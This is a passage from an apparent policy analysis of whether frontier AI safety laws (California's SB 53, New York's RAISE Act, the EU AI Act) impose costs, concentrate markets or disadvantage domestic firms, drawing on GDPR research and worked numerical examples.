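Eguiluz and colleagues also define innovation as responsible innovation, so a product developed without regard for ethics and accountability does not count. Under this definition, a rule that stops only irresponsible products cannot reduce innovation. The definition does not show how many useful products such a rule would stop.

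Bradford bases the trust argument partly on an experiment whose main result counts against it. Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb surveyed more than a thousand American managers and showed some of them, chosen at random, information about proposed AI rules. Those managers attached more importance to AI safety but reported less intention to adopt AI. (Cuéllar later helped lead the expert group that advised Newsom.) The managers were only stating their plans, however, and reading about a future rule is different from buying a product that already complies with one. Consumers might also react differently from managers.

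The telecommunications experiment by Godinho de Matos and Adjerid is more encouraging, since a fresh request for consent made customers more willing to share data. But the researchers varied only the timing of the request, and all the customers were under the same law, so the result does not show that the law itself made them more trusting.

Bradford cites Apple as a company that profited from protecting privacy. In April 2021 Apple began asking iPhone users whether they wanted apps to track them, and most said no. Meta's share price fell 26% in February 2022 after the company disclosed that the change would cost it billions of dollars a year, while Apple's advertising revenue rose sharply. Some of the revenue Apple gained may have come from Meta. Bradford also notes that Apple's privacy practices are a business strategy as well as a response to EU rules.

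Critics can reply that if trust helps companies sell, they will build it without a law. Advocates can answer that customers cannot inspect a frontier model for safety, so they have trouble rewarding more careful developers. One developer's accident can also damage trust in all the others, so each has too little reason to prevent its own accidents. This answer is sound in theory, but it shows only that a rule could raise trust, not that any existing rule has.

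The German privacy researchers, who might be expected to favour the trust argument, found that high data protection standards do not automatically produce a competitive advantage. Frontier safety laws may have an even smaller effect on consumers, because few chatbot users will read the developer's safety framework. Businesses that buy access to models are more likely to read it. Researchers could test for an effect on these buyers by showing some of them a developer's safety documents, telling half of that group that the law requires the developer to follow them, and comparing what each half buys.

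## Do costs found across millions of firms apply to a few frontier developers?

Supporters of frontier safety rules stress that the rules cover only a few very large companies. The GDPR affected more than 20 million firms, according to Demirer and colleagues. Whether findings about those firms apply to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic depends on what kind of cost the researchers measured.

### Four kinds of regulatory cost

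| Kind of cost | Example under the GDPR | How studies captured it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed paperwork | Writing a privacy policy | Company accounts and surveys of compliance spending |
| Costs that grow with output | Answering each customer's request for their data | The cloud study's estimated surcharge on stored data |
| Delay | Launching in the United States first because of legal risk in Europe | Hardly at all, apart from a few interviews |
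| Products never offered | An app whose developer gives up | Indirectly, through counts of apps, venture deals and surveys about abandoned projects |

Some GDPR duties carry both a fixed cost and a cost that grows with output. Demirer and colleagues include hiring a data protection officer among these, and note that 18% of firms hire more than one. They also include handling customers' requests to delete or transfer data, which 64% of firms do manually and only 1% have fully automated.

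They also quote industry estimates that compliance cost about €1.7 million at small and medium-sized firms and more than €70 million at large organisations. If these are right, large organisations paid at least 40 times as much. Their revenue can easily be a thousand times as large, so they still spent a smaller share of it on compliance, but the cost is far from fixed.

Losses from delayed and abandoned products are harder to find in the data because companies don't record them as compliance expenses. A company that launches six months late, for example, records lower revenue. Frey and Presidente's figure for lost profits would include such losses, but company accounts don't show how much of the total they make up.

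### A fixed cost of €2 million

If a rule costs every firm €2 million a year in staff time and legal fees, a firm with €5 million in revenue would spend 40% of it on compliance, and would probably close or never start. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its revenue would be $68 billion a year, and the same €2 million would be about 0.003% of it, treating a euro as a dollar, which makes little difference here. The rule would have to cost Anthropic about $27 billion a year to take the same share of its revenue as it takes from the small firm.

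A developer that has just passed the $500 million threshold for the heavier state duties would pay 0.4%. That is more than a hundred times Anthropic's share, but still a small part of the developer's operating costs.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a company can afford. In the same quarter, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Even so, three months' share of the €2 million would equal less than 0.1% of that loss.

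### What a one-month delay could cost

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at about $5.67 billion a month. Suppose a new model would raise that by 5%, and a rule delays its release by one month. The company misses about $283 million in sales. Some customers will simply buy a month later, and the company saves the computing power it would have used to serve the others. If it recovers half of the sales, and would have kept 40 cents of each remaining dollar after costs, it loses:

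$5.67 billion × 5% × 50% × 40% = $57 million

This is about 28 times the €2 million in paperwork. One day of delay would cost $1.9 million, nearly as much as a year of paperwork.

The 5%, 50% and 40% are assumptions, not Anthropic's figures. A delay would cost little if the model barely improved on its predecessor, and more if customers left permanently for a rival. If a rule delayed every developer by a month, each would lose fewer customers to the others. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in one quarter, so 5% is not an unreasonably high guess for a major model.

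Governments can interrupt a frontier model's sales, as the export control order against Anthropic showed. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the suspension on 13 June, and Anthropic had restored access by 1 July, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). Anthropic's revenue still rose by about 144% that quarter, though it might have risen further without an interruption of over two weeks. The episode illustrates what lost availability can involve, but it isn't evidence of what frontier safety rules do.

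The state laws create no waiting period. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a developer can publish its transparency report when it releases the model, and no official has to approve either. The law can still delay a release, because a large developer must follow its own safety framework. If the framework promises a test before release and the test takes an extra month, the developer must wait or break the law.

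The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A recall could easily cost a developer more than many years of paperwork.

### Published estimates of compliance costs

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the non-profit The Future Society, gives the most detailed estimate of the cost of complying with the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. It is based on a European Parliament draft that was stricter than the other versions under negotiation. It assumes that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would spend three months evaluating a model trained with 10^24 operations, and longer on larger models. It also includes the cost of an outside evaluation, repeated after a failed first attempt, and €360,000 for documentation and quality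 management.

| Training compute (operations) | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

On these assumptions, compliance is close to a fixed cost, since investment rises 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest while compliance costs rise by about 70%.

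The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and some of its choices make the cost look small. It compares the compliance cost of one model with the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse. If one model used up a tenth of the hardware's value, the compliance share at 10^26 FLOP would be about 0.6% instead of 0.07%. The estimate also leaves out delay and the cost of securing a model against theft.

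The main estimate of the work needed to comply with New York's RAISE Act comes from an opponent, Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published by AEI. Rinehart asked several chatbots to read the bill and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $300 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $843,000, or 0.17% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million.

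The wide range may only reflect how little information a chatbot has about work that no company had yet done under the law, though Rinehart takes it as a sign that the law's cost is unpredictable. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a posted chatbot answer of this kind, estimates 400 to 600 hours for writing safety protocols, although major developers already publish similar documents. Rinehart also estimated the cost of the June 2025 text, which required outside audits that New York later dropped.

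Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have required frontier developers to report to it every quarter. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, the department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies. Industry groups objected that the estimate was much too low. They may be right, since a 2018 government audit found that one official estimate of paperwork costs was too low by as much as $270 million, though it found that another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

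Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for SB 53. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis lists costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections.

The estimates from both sides are below €2 million per model or per year. None uses developers' own records, so their agreement is weak evidence. But the true cost would have to be several times higher than these estimates to reach 1% of revenue at a developer earning $500 million, and hundreds of times higher at Anthropic.

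The high-risk duties could be a much larger burden for the firms they cover. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by as much as 17%. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) relies on the same two figures. A cost of €400,000 would be 8% of a year's revenue for a firm that takes in €5 million.

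The Commission's forecast of about €10,000 per provider is far lower. Part of the gap may depend on whether a company already has a quality management system. According to The Future Society, the Commission's 2021 assessment estimated the cost of a new system at about €330,000. An established maker of medical devices probably has one already, but a ten-person software company may not.

A rule that costs each firm little can also cost a lot in total if it covers many firms. California expected its rules on automated decisions to cost $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year, but $835 million altogether. By comparison, a rule that cost 15 frontier developers $2 million each would cost $30 million in total.

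### Will more companies cross the thresholds?

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that more companies may cross a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper. Cheaper training would also raise compliance costs as a share of investment above The Future Society's low estimates. A compliance cost of about €1 million is 0.42% of a €234 million investment, but it would be 20% if a company could train the same model for €5 million.

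SB 53 deals with much of this by reserving its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has only lighter duties, such as publishing the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million in response to opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Morrison Foerster explains that New York originally defined large developers by compute and then adopted the same revenue threshold.

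The revenue threshold could still cover more companies than legislators intended. SB 53 doesn't adjust it for inflation, so at 3% inflation it would fall to about $372 million in today's money after ten years. The law also adds up the revenue of companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a large company counts as large.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. It can only recommend changes, and under the statute its recommendations must keep the heavier duties aimed at "well-resourced" developers. But the legislature also found that smaller companies' models might become dangerous enough to need another law.

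The objection is stronger in the EU, which has no revenue threshold. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a provider whose model passes the compute threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the Commission must also update the thresholds. If it fails to raise them as computing gets cheaper, the EU's frontier rules could begin to burden small companies much as the GDPR did.

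### Costs for firms that build on the models

A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model, training it a little further for a particular task, would not normally count as a frontier developer under SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model and used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute to train it. Fine-tuning normally takes a tiny fraction of that amount.

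California's vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by covering some fine-tuned models once the fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Rinehart criticised also applied to models built on covered ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended law uses California's definitions instead.

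The EU's position is less obvious from the Act itself. A critic quoted by TechRepublic asks whether a company that fine-tunes an open-source model becomes its "provider" and takes on the compliance burden. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this normally happens only if the changes use more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The Act also helps these firms by requiring developers to supply documentation to companies that build on their models (European Commission, 2025).

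SB 53 has no equivalent of the GDPR rules that pushed work onto suppliers, but developers could still pass on their own costs through higher prices. If Anthropic spread a €2 million cost evenly over its revenue, a startup that spends $1 million a year on Anthropic's models would pay about $29 more. A delay to a new model would matter more to the startup than the price rise.

### Open-weight models

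Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Once people have copies, the developer can't monitor their use, fix them or recall them. A frontier rule that required any of these would in effect ban open release.

SB 53 avoids most of the problem. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, and the law doesn't require anyone to monitor downloaded copies or be able to shut them down. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm from combining a model with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

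However, releasing the weights counts as deployment, so a large developer must first review whether its safeguards are adequate. If users could easily remove the safeguards, its own framework might forbid the release. The developer would then lose whatever it would have gained from offering the product, which could far exceed the cost of the paperwork.

EU law is harder on developers of open-source models with systemic risk. It exempts many open-source models from documentation duties, but not these. Their developers must reduce systemic risks, like others whose models pose systemic risk, but have to do most of this before release because they will have little control afterwards. A recall would do little about copies people had already downloaded. Studies of the GDPR can't show how much of a burden this is, because no GDPR duty closely resembles it.

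### Uncertainty as a cost

Developers can't be sure what the new laws require. SB 53 fines a large developer for breaking its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear". The statute excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such defence for breaking a framework. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), a regulator in New York can write further rules, and the 72 hours for reporting an incident can begin with a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred.

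The cap on penalties limits the danger in California. At the maximum of $1 million each, 100 violations would cost Anthropic 0.15% of a year's revenue, but a developer earning $500 million a year would lose a fifth of its revenue. A developer can also protect itself by writing a vaguer framework, which keeps its costs down but makes the law less useful.

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be about $2 billion for Anthropic. Even a 1% chance of that fine has an expected cost of $20 million, more than ten times The Future Society's cost estimate for its largest model. European developers and lawyers therefore have good reason to treat unclear wording as expensive.

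Leaving frontier AI without a statute doesn't remove the uncertainty. After the order against Anthropic, the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research.

### Which GDPR findings carry over

The finding that GDPR compliance burdens small firms more than large ones should also hold for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which likewise apply to firms of every size. But the GDPR estimate of how large the effect is does not transfer, because firms pay for high-risk compliance separately for each AI system, while the cloud study measured an added cost of storing data.

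The same finding is a poor guide to the heavier duties in the American frontier laws. The EU's general-purpose duties are an intermediate case, since only the cost of training keeps small companies outside their scope. The GDPR evidence that uncertainty is expensive applies to all of these laws. The evidence that firms reacted more where they expected strict enforcement also applies to all of them, but it matters more in the EU because the fines there are much larger.

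Almost none of the GDPR research helps estimate the effect of delay, which could be the largest cost of a frontier rule. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is too early to assess in detail how the new transparency laws affect developers' risk management. There are too few frontier developers for a reliable difference-in-differences study, but a regulator could ask each of them for detailed records, which would be impossible with 20 million firms.

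To settle the paperwork question, developers would have to record the staff hours and outside fees for each duty, then subtract what they were already spending. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* is a starting point because it matches the published practices of more than a dozen companies to a draft of the EU code. For the high-risk duties, researchers could collect the cost per system from December 2027, by size of firm and by whether the firm already had a quality management system.

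To measure delay, developers would have to log when each model was commercially ready, when they released it and the cause of each day in between. They would also have to separate the tests a law required from those they would have run anyway. If a day's delay costs a company like Anthropic about as much as a year's paperwork, a release log accurate to within a few days would be more useful than a perfect count of staff hours.

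## Would AI rules concentrate the market as the GDPR did?

Economists who studied the outside suppliers that websites use found that Google gained market share when the GDPR took effect. There are three common explanations. Websites that cut back on suppliers tended to keep the biggest ones. Users may consent more readily to companies they know. And a company with plenty of its own data has less need to exchange data with partners, which the GDPR made legally risky. Vance assumes that something similar would happen in AI when he warns that AI rules would benefit incumbents.

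### The concentration index

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results. Four firms with 25% each give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American antitrust agencies now treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to Akimitsu's study of the AI supply chain, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Before 2023 their cut-off was 2,500.

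The index depends only on market shares, so it can rise while every firm loses business. Suppose websites have 100 contracts with suppliers, 40 with one large company and 10 with each of six small ones. The index is 40² + 6 × 10² = 2,200. A privacy law then leads websites to end four contracts with the large company and two with each small one. The large company's share rises to 43% (36 of the remaining 84 contracts), and the index rises to about 2,380.

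A higher index doesn't prove that customers are worse off, because a firm may have grown by offering a better product.

### Why a consent rule can favour a large firm

Seven years before the GDPR took effect, *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011; published in a journal in 2015) explained how a consent rule could keep small firms out of a market. It describes a general company that serves all of a customer's needs fairly well and a specialist that serves a few of them better.

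For example, suppose a general news site covers all of a reader's interests with a quality of 6. A celebrity news site could cover a fifth of them with a quality of 10. Covering all of a reader's interests earns $100 with targeted advertising and $50 without it, so covering a fifth of them earns $20 with it and $10 without it. Starting the celebrity site costs $15 per reader.

1. Without a consent rule, the reader uses both sites. The specialist earns $20, which covers its $15 cost, so it enters the market. The general site earns $80.
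2. A new law makes each site ask for consent before it uses personal data. Reading and answering the request costs the reader the equivalent of 1 unit of quality per site.
3. The reader accepts this cost for the general site, which provides most of what they read. The specialist adds only 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8, so the reader would rather do without it than answer its request.
4. The specialist could avoid asking by showing untargeted advertising. It would then earn $10, which is less than its $15 cost, so it never starts.
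5. The general site keeps the whole market and earns $100.

The law treats both sites alike, but a reader must make the effort to consent once per company, however much or little the company offers. This gives the large site an advantage even if its reputation is no better. Campbell and colleagues add that if people also trust large firms more, small ones could find it even harder to get consent.

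"Privacy Regulation and Market Structure" (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2015) finds that consent requirements favor generalist firms over specialists less when firms charge for their products. A specialist can then cut its price to make up for the trouble of consenting, which a free website can't do.

### What happened to websites' suppliers

Most websites rely on outside companies to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which of these suppliers popular websites contacted when someone opened the homepage. The researchers made their browser look like a French visitor's and scanned the sites just before the GDPR took effect, then 13 more times by early December 2018. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) used a larger sample that included less popular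 sites, with data starting a year before the law took effect.

| | Johnson and colleagues | Peukert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 27,303 | More than 110,000 |
| Location of the scans | France (simulated) | California |
| Fall in outside suppliers or their web domains per site | 15% after one week | 7.6% for EU sites with EU visitors, 2.2% where neither was in the EU |
| Concentration index | From 146 to 171 | Up 16 points from 951 |
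| Google's share | From 28.8% to 31.9% | Up 0.3 points from 29.7% |

The two starting levels differ so much because Johnson and colleagues counted Google's services as separate suppliers when they calculated the index, while Peukert and colleagues treated Google as one company. If Johnson and colleagues had done the same, Google's 28.8% share alone would have contributed 829 points to their index before the law, and its 31.9% share would have contributed 1,018 afterwards.

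The team scanning from California also found a much smaller increase in concentration, perhaps because its scans missed changes that websites made only for European visitors. Both teams found that Google lost business in absolute terms. In the French scans, for example, the share of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78% to 72%. Without Google and Facebook, the concentration index in those scans would have fallen slightly.

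The increase in the overall index had disappeared by the end of 2018, when websites were again using about as many suppliers as before. In advertising, the category regulators had criticised most, websites still used 6% fewer suppliers than before the law, and the index was still 6% higher. Stricter enforcement might have made the change last. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group and only one scan from before the law, so they trust their estimate for the first week more than the later ones.

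Their data also help distinguish between the explanations. Websites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. The index rose by 25 points both among sites with a known privacy pop-up tool and among those without one, so users' consent choices probably did not drive the increase. A separate survey of 1,000 popular European sites found that none listed its suppliers on the first consent screen, so few users would have seen which companies they were agreeing to.

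This counts against consent as the reason large suppliers gained, but the theory may still apply to websites. Johnson cites indirect evidence that smaller sites get consent from a lower share of their visitors. Evidence on traffic is mixed. One study in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* found that visits fell by 10% to 21% at smaller sites and by 2% to 9% at popular ones. Another found that small and large sites lost visits while medium-sized ones did not.

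The explanation based on a company's own data is plausible but less well tested. Peukert and colleagues point out that a website can be jointly liable for what an outside supplier does with personal data, while a company that keeps data in-house can control the risk itself. In the French scans, the index rose by 19% among suppliers likely to use personal data and by 6% among the rest. This fits the idea that legal risk mattered, but websites could also have kept Google because its products were better. Neither team observed prices, so neither could tell whether websites paid more.

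### Would this happen among frontier developers?

Frontier safety rules reproduce none of these three mechanisms. SB 53 doesn't make a business liable for its AI supplier's compliance, so the business has no new legal reason to drop a small developer. Chatbot users don't have to consent to a safety framework, and the rules don't restrict the exchange of data between companies. The GDPR's restrictions on that exchange may help developers such as Google and Meta that have their own consumer data, but they would do so without any AI rules.

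The cost of computing limits entry far more than compliance does. The Future Society estimates that a model at 10^26 operations needs an investment about 1,400 times the cost of compliance. The chip supply is also highly concentrated, and repealing every AI safety law would not change that. Akimitsu puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 8,100 for the advanced packaging of AI chips and at 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips, because one company makes them all.

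Concentration among AI models has been falling. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of AI prices, estimates that the concentration index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's share grew from zero to 13% within 18 months. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and far below California's threshold. A company can therefore take a large share of the market with a model trained on too little compute to trigger the frontier rules automatically, although the European Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk.

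These shares are rough because developers don't publish comparable sales figures. The study's index of 2,086 indicates a highly concentrated market under the current American cut-off. Akimitsu, however, puts the index for use of frontier models at about 1,150, which is what nearly nine firms of equal size would produce. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives a figure equivalent to only 360, because it counts business relationships rather than sales.

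A frontier rule could still concentrate the market if it drove a developer out. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a theoretical market in which a company supplies an AI model to firms that adapt it, and a regulator sets a minimum safety level for the resulting products. In that market, the rule does not reduce total investment in safety, but an overly strict one can make the supplier leave. If one of five equal developers left and the others shared its customers equally, the concentration index would rise from 2,000 to 2,500. Current American rules are unlikely to drive a developer out because they set no minimum safety level. A recall in the EU, or a developer's refusal to release a model there, could have a larger effect on the European market.

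### Firms that build on AI models

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems are more likely to concentrate the market as the GDPR did. An employer buying software to rank job applicants may worry that a ten-person startup will fail to comply and have to withdraw its product. A large supplier with lawyers and a finished conformity assessment looks safer, as Google did to websites in 2018.

Campbell and colleagues' theory could apply to these purchases too, with the cost of vetting a supplier replacing the cost of consent. Suppose a bank spends €20,000 on legal and technical checks for each new AI supplier, and a specialist's tool is worth €15,000 more to it than the equivalent from a general supplier it has already checked. The bank will stay with the general supplier unless the specialist cuts its price by more than €5,000. AI companies usually charge business customers, so some specialists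 could afford that cut, and the effect should be weaker than among free websites.

A company that makes both the model and the product built on it may have a further advantage, because it can get the technical documents it needs from its own staff, while a startup depends on a supplier. The AI Act's documentation duty for general-purpose models reduces this advantage.

Some of these markets may already be concentrated. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) measured which developers' models people used for different tasks in 2025 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. A few commercial developers dominated translation, programming, and legal and health-related tasks. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, so they can't have directly caused this concentration. The study also covers the models behind the products, and many hiring tools can compete even if only a few developers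 supply their models.

### Do size thresholds protect smaller rivals?

A safety rule can entrench incumbents only if it burdens their rivals more than it burdens them. The heavier duties in California and New York burden incumbents more, because rivals below the revenue threshold are exempt. Any direct effect of these duties on competition between large and small developers should slightly favor the small ones.

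The claim is stronger for a developer just above the revenue threshold, which spends a larger share of its revenue on compliance than OpenAI or Anthropic does. It is also stronger for small developers in the EU, where the rules have no revenue threshold.

Opponents can also reply that a threshold discourages growth, but this objection depends on compliance costs being much higher than the published estimates. Suppose crossing $500 million in revenue costs a developer $2 million a year, and it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. Its profit would be lower than just before the threshold until its revenue reached $510 million. A developer growing by 20% a year would get there in about six weeks, so it would have little reason to stop growing. If crossing cost $20 million a year, it would have to reach $600 million, which would take a year. Splitting into several companies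 wouldn't help a developer avoid the threshold, because SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue.

Compute thresholds may influence decisions more, since a developer chooses how much computation to use before it trains a model. DeepSeek's success suggests that a company can do well with models trained using fewer than 10^25 operations. If many developers stayed below that threshold to avoid the EU's duties, the thresholds would limit the size of models but might not concentrate the market.

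### What market data would show

Akimitsu's study is dated 3 August 2026, the day after the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, so its figures are a useful baseline. Researchers should average them with data from several other months, because Anthropic may have temporarily lost customers when it withdrew two models that summer. They should then recalculate the index every quarter by the same method, preferably using revenue, because switching from measuring business relationships to measuring revenue could change the index more than any law would.

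A rise in the index for frontier models would by itself be weak evidence that AI rules had concentrated the market, because a chip shortage or one very successful model could also cause it and there is no good comparison group. More direct evidence would be a developer's internal records showing that it left a market because of a rule, or an unusual number of models trained with just under 10^25 or 10^26 operations. To check whether the revenue threshold discourages growth, researchers could look for developers that stay just under $500 million.

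The high-risk duties will allow a better test when they start to apply to the listed areas in December 2027. Researchers could compare hiring software with AI marketing software sold in the same countries, which generally falls outside the high-risk class. If the concentration index rose by 300 points for hiring software and by 50 for marketing software, the duties might explain about 250 points, provided concentration in the two markets had moved together before the duties applied. Purchasing records would show whether employers that dropped a supplier usually dropped the smaller one, and prices would show whether customers paid more. The comparison should run for several years, because Johnson and colleagues found that most of the increase in concentration seen one week after the GDPR took effect had disappeared about six months later.

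## Do rules that bind foreign and domestic sellers alike hurt domestic firms?

Google gained market share under the GDPR, although the law bound it in Europe just as it bound its European competitors. The AI Act also covers foreign sellers, so two firms that offer the same product to the same European customer face the same rule, wherever they are based. European firms can still lose more, because most of them depend more on European customers than foreign firms do.

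### Whom the two laws cover

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, even for free. According to its preamble, it must be apparent that the company intends to serve them, for example because customers can order in a local language and currency. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough to show this intention.

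The law is stricter for companies established in the EU because they must follow it wherever their customers live. A Berlin firm with a customer in Texas must apply it to that customer's data, while a Texan competitor not established in the EU must apply it only to the data of customers in the EU.

The AI Act, by contrast, covers any provider that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, as well as some foreign firms whose systems' output is used in the EU (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A Berlin firm that sold hiring software only in Texas would generally not have a provider's duties. But the Act also covers companies located in the EU that use AI, so European employers that use hiring software have duties that most of their American competitors do not.

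Buyers can also suffer when a regulator acts against a foreign seller. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT, an American product. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by about 9% during the ban. That is a very large gap to attribute to the absence of one chatbot for about a month, so other news may explain part of it.

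### The same cost per sale, a different burden

Suppose a European and an American firm each sell €100 million of software a year, and an EU rule costs both of them €2 for every €100 they sell in Europe. The European firm makes 90% of its sales there and the American firm 25%:

European firm: €100 million × 90% × 2% = €1.8 million

American firm: €100 million × 25% × 2% = €0.5 million

If each normally earns a 10% profit and cannot raise its prices, the European firm loses 18% of its profit and the American firm 5%. The rule adds the same €2 to either firm's cost of serving a European customer, so it doesn't make the European firm less competitive for that customer. But the European firm has €1.3 million less than its competitor to spend on research or on expanding abroad.

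The difference depends on how much of its business each firm runs under the rule:

| Sales that carry the €2 cost | European firm | American firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in the EU only | €1.8 million | €0.5 million |
| All sales by the European firm, EU sales by the American one (closest to the GDPR) | €2 million | €0.5 million |
| All sales by both firms | €2 million | €2 million |

An American firm would choose to comply worldwide if running a separate European version cost more than the extra €1.5 million. Many websites did something like this after the GDPR. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a finding that 58% of popular websites offered Americans the right both to delete their data and to take it elsewhere. It predicts that some of the AI Act's high-risk requirements will spread in the same way, especially those that cost little per customer or that would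 force a developer to split its product into two versions early on.

Fixed compliance costs can favour domestic firms by driving out small foreign competitors. If compliance costs €1 million regardless of sales, a foreign firm with €2 billion in European sales will stay, but one with €2 million will probably leave, and European competitors can take its customers. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argues that applying the AI Act promptly would give European startups a stable home market in which to grow before foreign competitors adapt. Prompt application is more likely to protect them from small foreign firms than from Google or Microsoft, which can afford to adapt quickly.

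### Evidence on foreign and domestic firms

The GDPR clearly cost some foreign firms money. Frey and Presidente compared firms by their exposure to the EU market and found a 2.1% fall in profits among foreign technology firms. They excluded European companies, so the result can't show whether those companies lost more. On average, the foreign technology industries they studied made less than 1% of their consumer sales in the EU, so the estimate depends heavily on the few industries that sold much more there.

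Motoki and Pinto (2025), in *Regulating data*, found that American firms exposed to the GDPR lost 0.7% to 1.1% of their market value, relative to unexposed firms, in the week it took effect. The law had been public for two years by then, so share prices may already have reflected some of its cost. The exposed firms still increased their investment more than the others.

Foreign firms can reduce their exposure to a market's rules by selling elsewhere. Quan (2023), in *Tracing Out International Data Flow*, found that the EU's share of sales at American data-intensive firms fell by 8% after the GDPR. A fall of that size would take a firm from making 25% of its sales in the EU to making 23% there. A European firm that makes 90% of its sales at home would find it much harder to shift its sales to other markets.

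European startups may also lose foreign investors, even if those investors' other companies face the same rule. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied deals from 2014 to 2019 and found that American investors made fewer investments in the EU after the GDPR took effect, especially in newer and data-related companies. They partly offset the fall by investing alongside others, often in deals led by a European investor. *The GDPR and International Trade* (2025), by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, concluded more broadly that the law increased trust but harmed the EU's trade and productivity through compliance costs, uncertainty and obstacles to moving data across borders.

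Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* repeats Draghi's figure of 20% higher data costs for European firms in a critique of EU rules. The figure mostly compares firms under the GDPR with firms outside it. Demirer and colleagues' study left out multinationals, so many of the American firms in it probably had few European customers. The figure is therefore not direct evidence that European firms are at a disadvantage when they compete with American firms for the same European customers.

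The evidence on the AI Act is thinner and partly contradicts the idea that exposure to Europe is a burden. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), published by the International Monetary Fund, examined share prices around the Commission's proposal of April 2021. Firms with both a deeper presence in the EU and faster hiring for AI jobs earned higher returns, and the effect was stronger for high-risk AI. The paper attributes this to experience with EU regulation, which investors apparently expected to help firms cope with another EU law. But firms with a presence in the EU are not necessarily European, and investors' reaction in 2021 cannot show what the duties will cost once they apply. Share prices also provide no evidence about unlisted startups.

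In an industry survey of small developers, a third of the European respondents had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had not, according to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. The Europeans were also less confident than American startups that they could comply with new laws. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, so the respondents must have been reacting mainly to other rules or preparing early.

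### Can both sides be the main victim?

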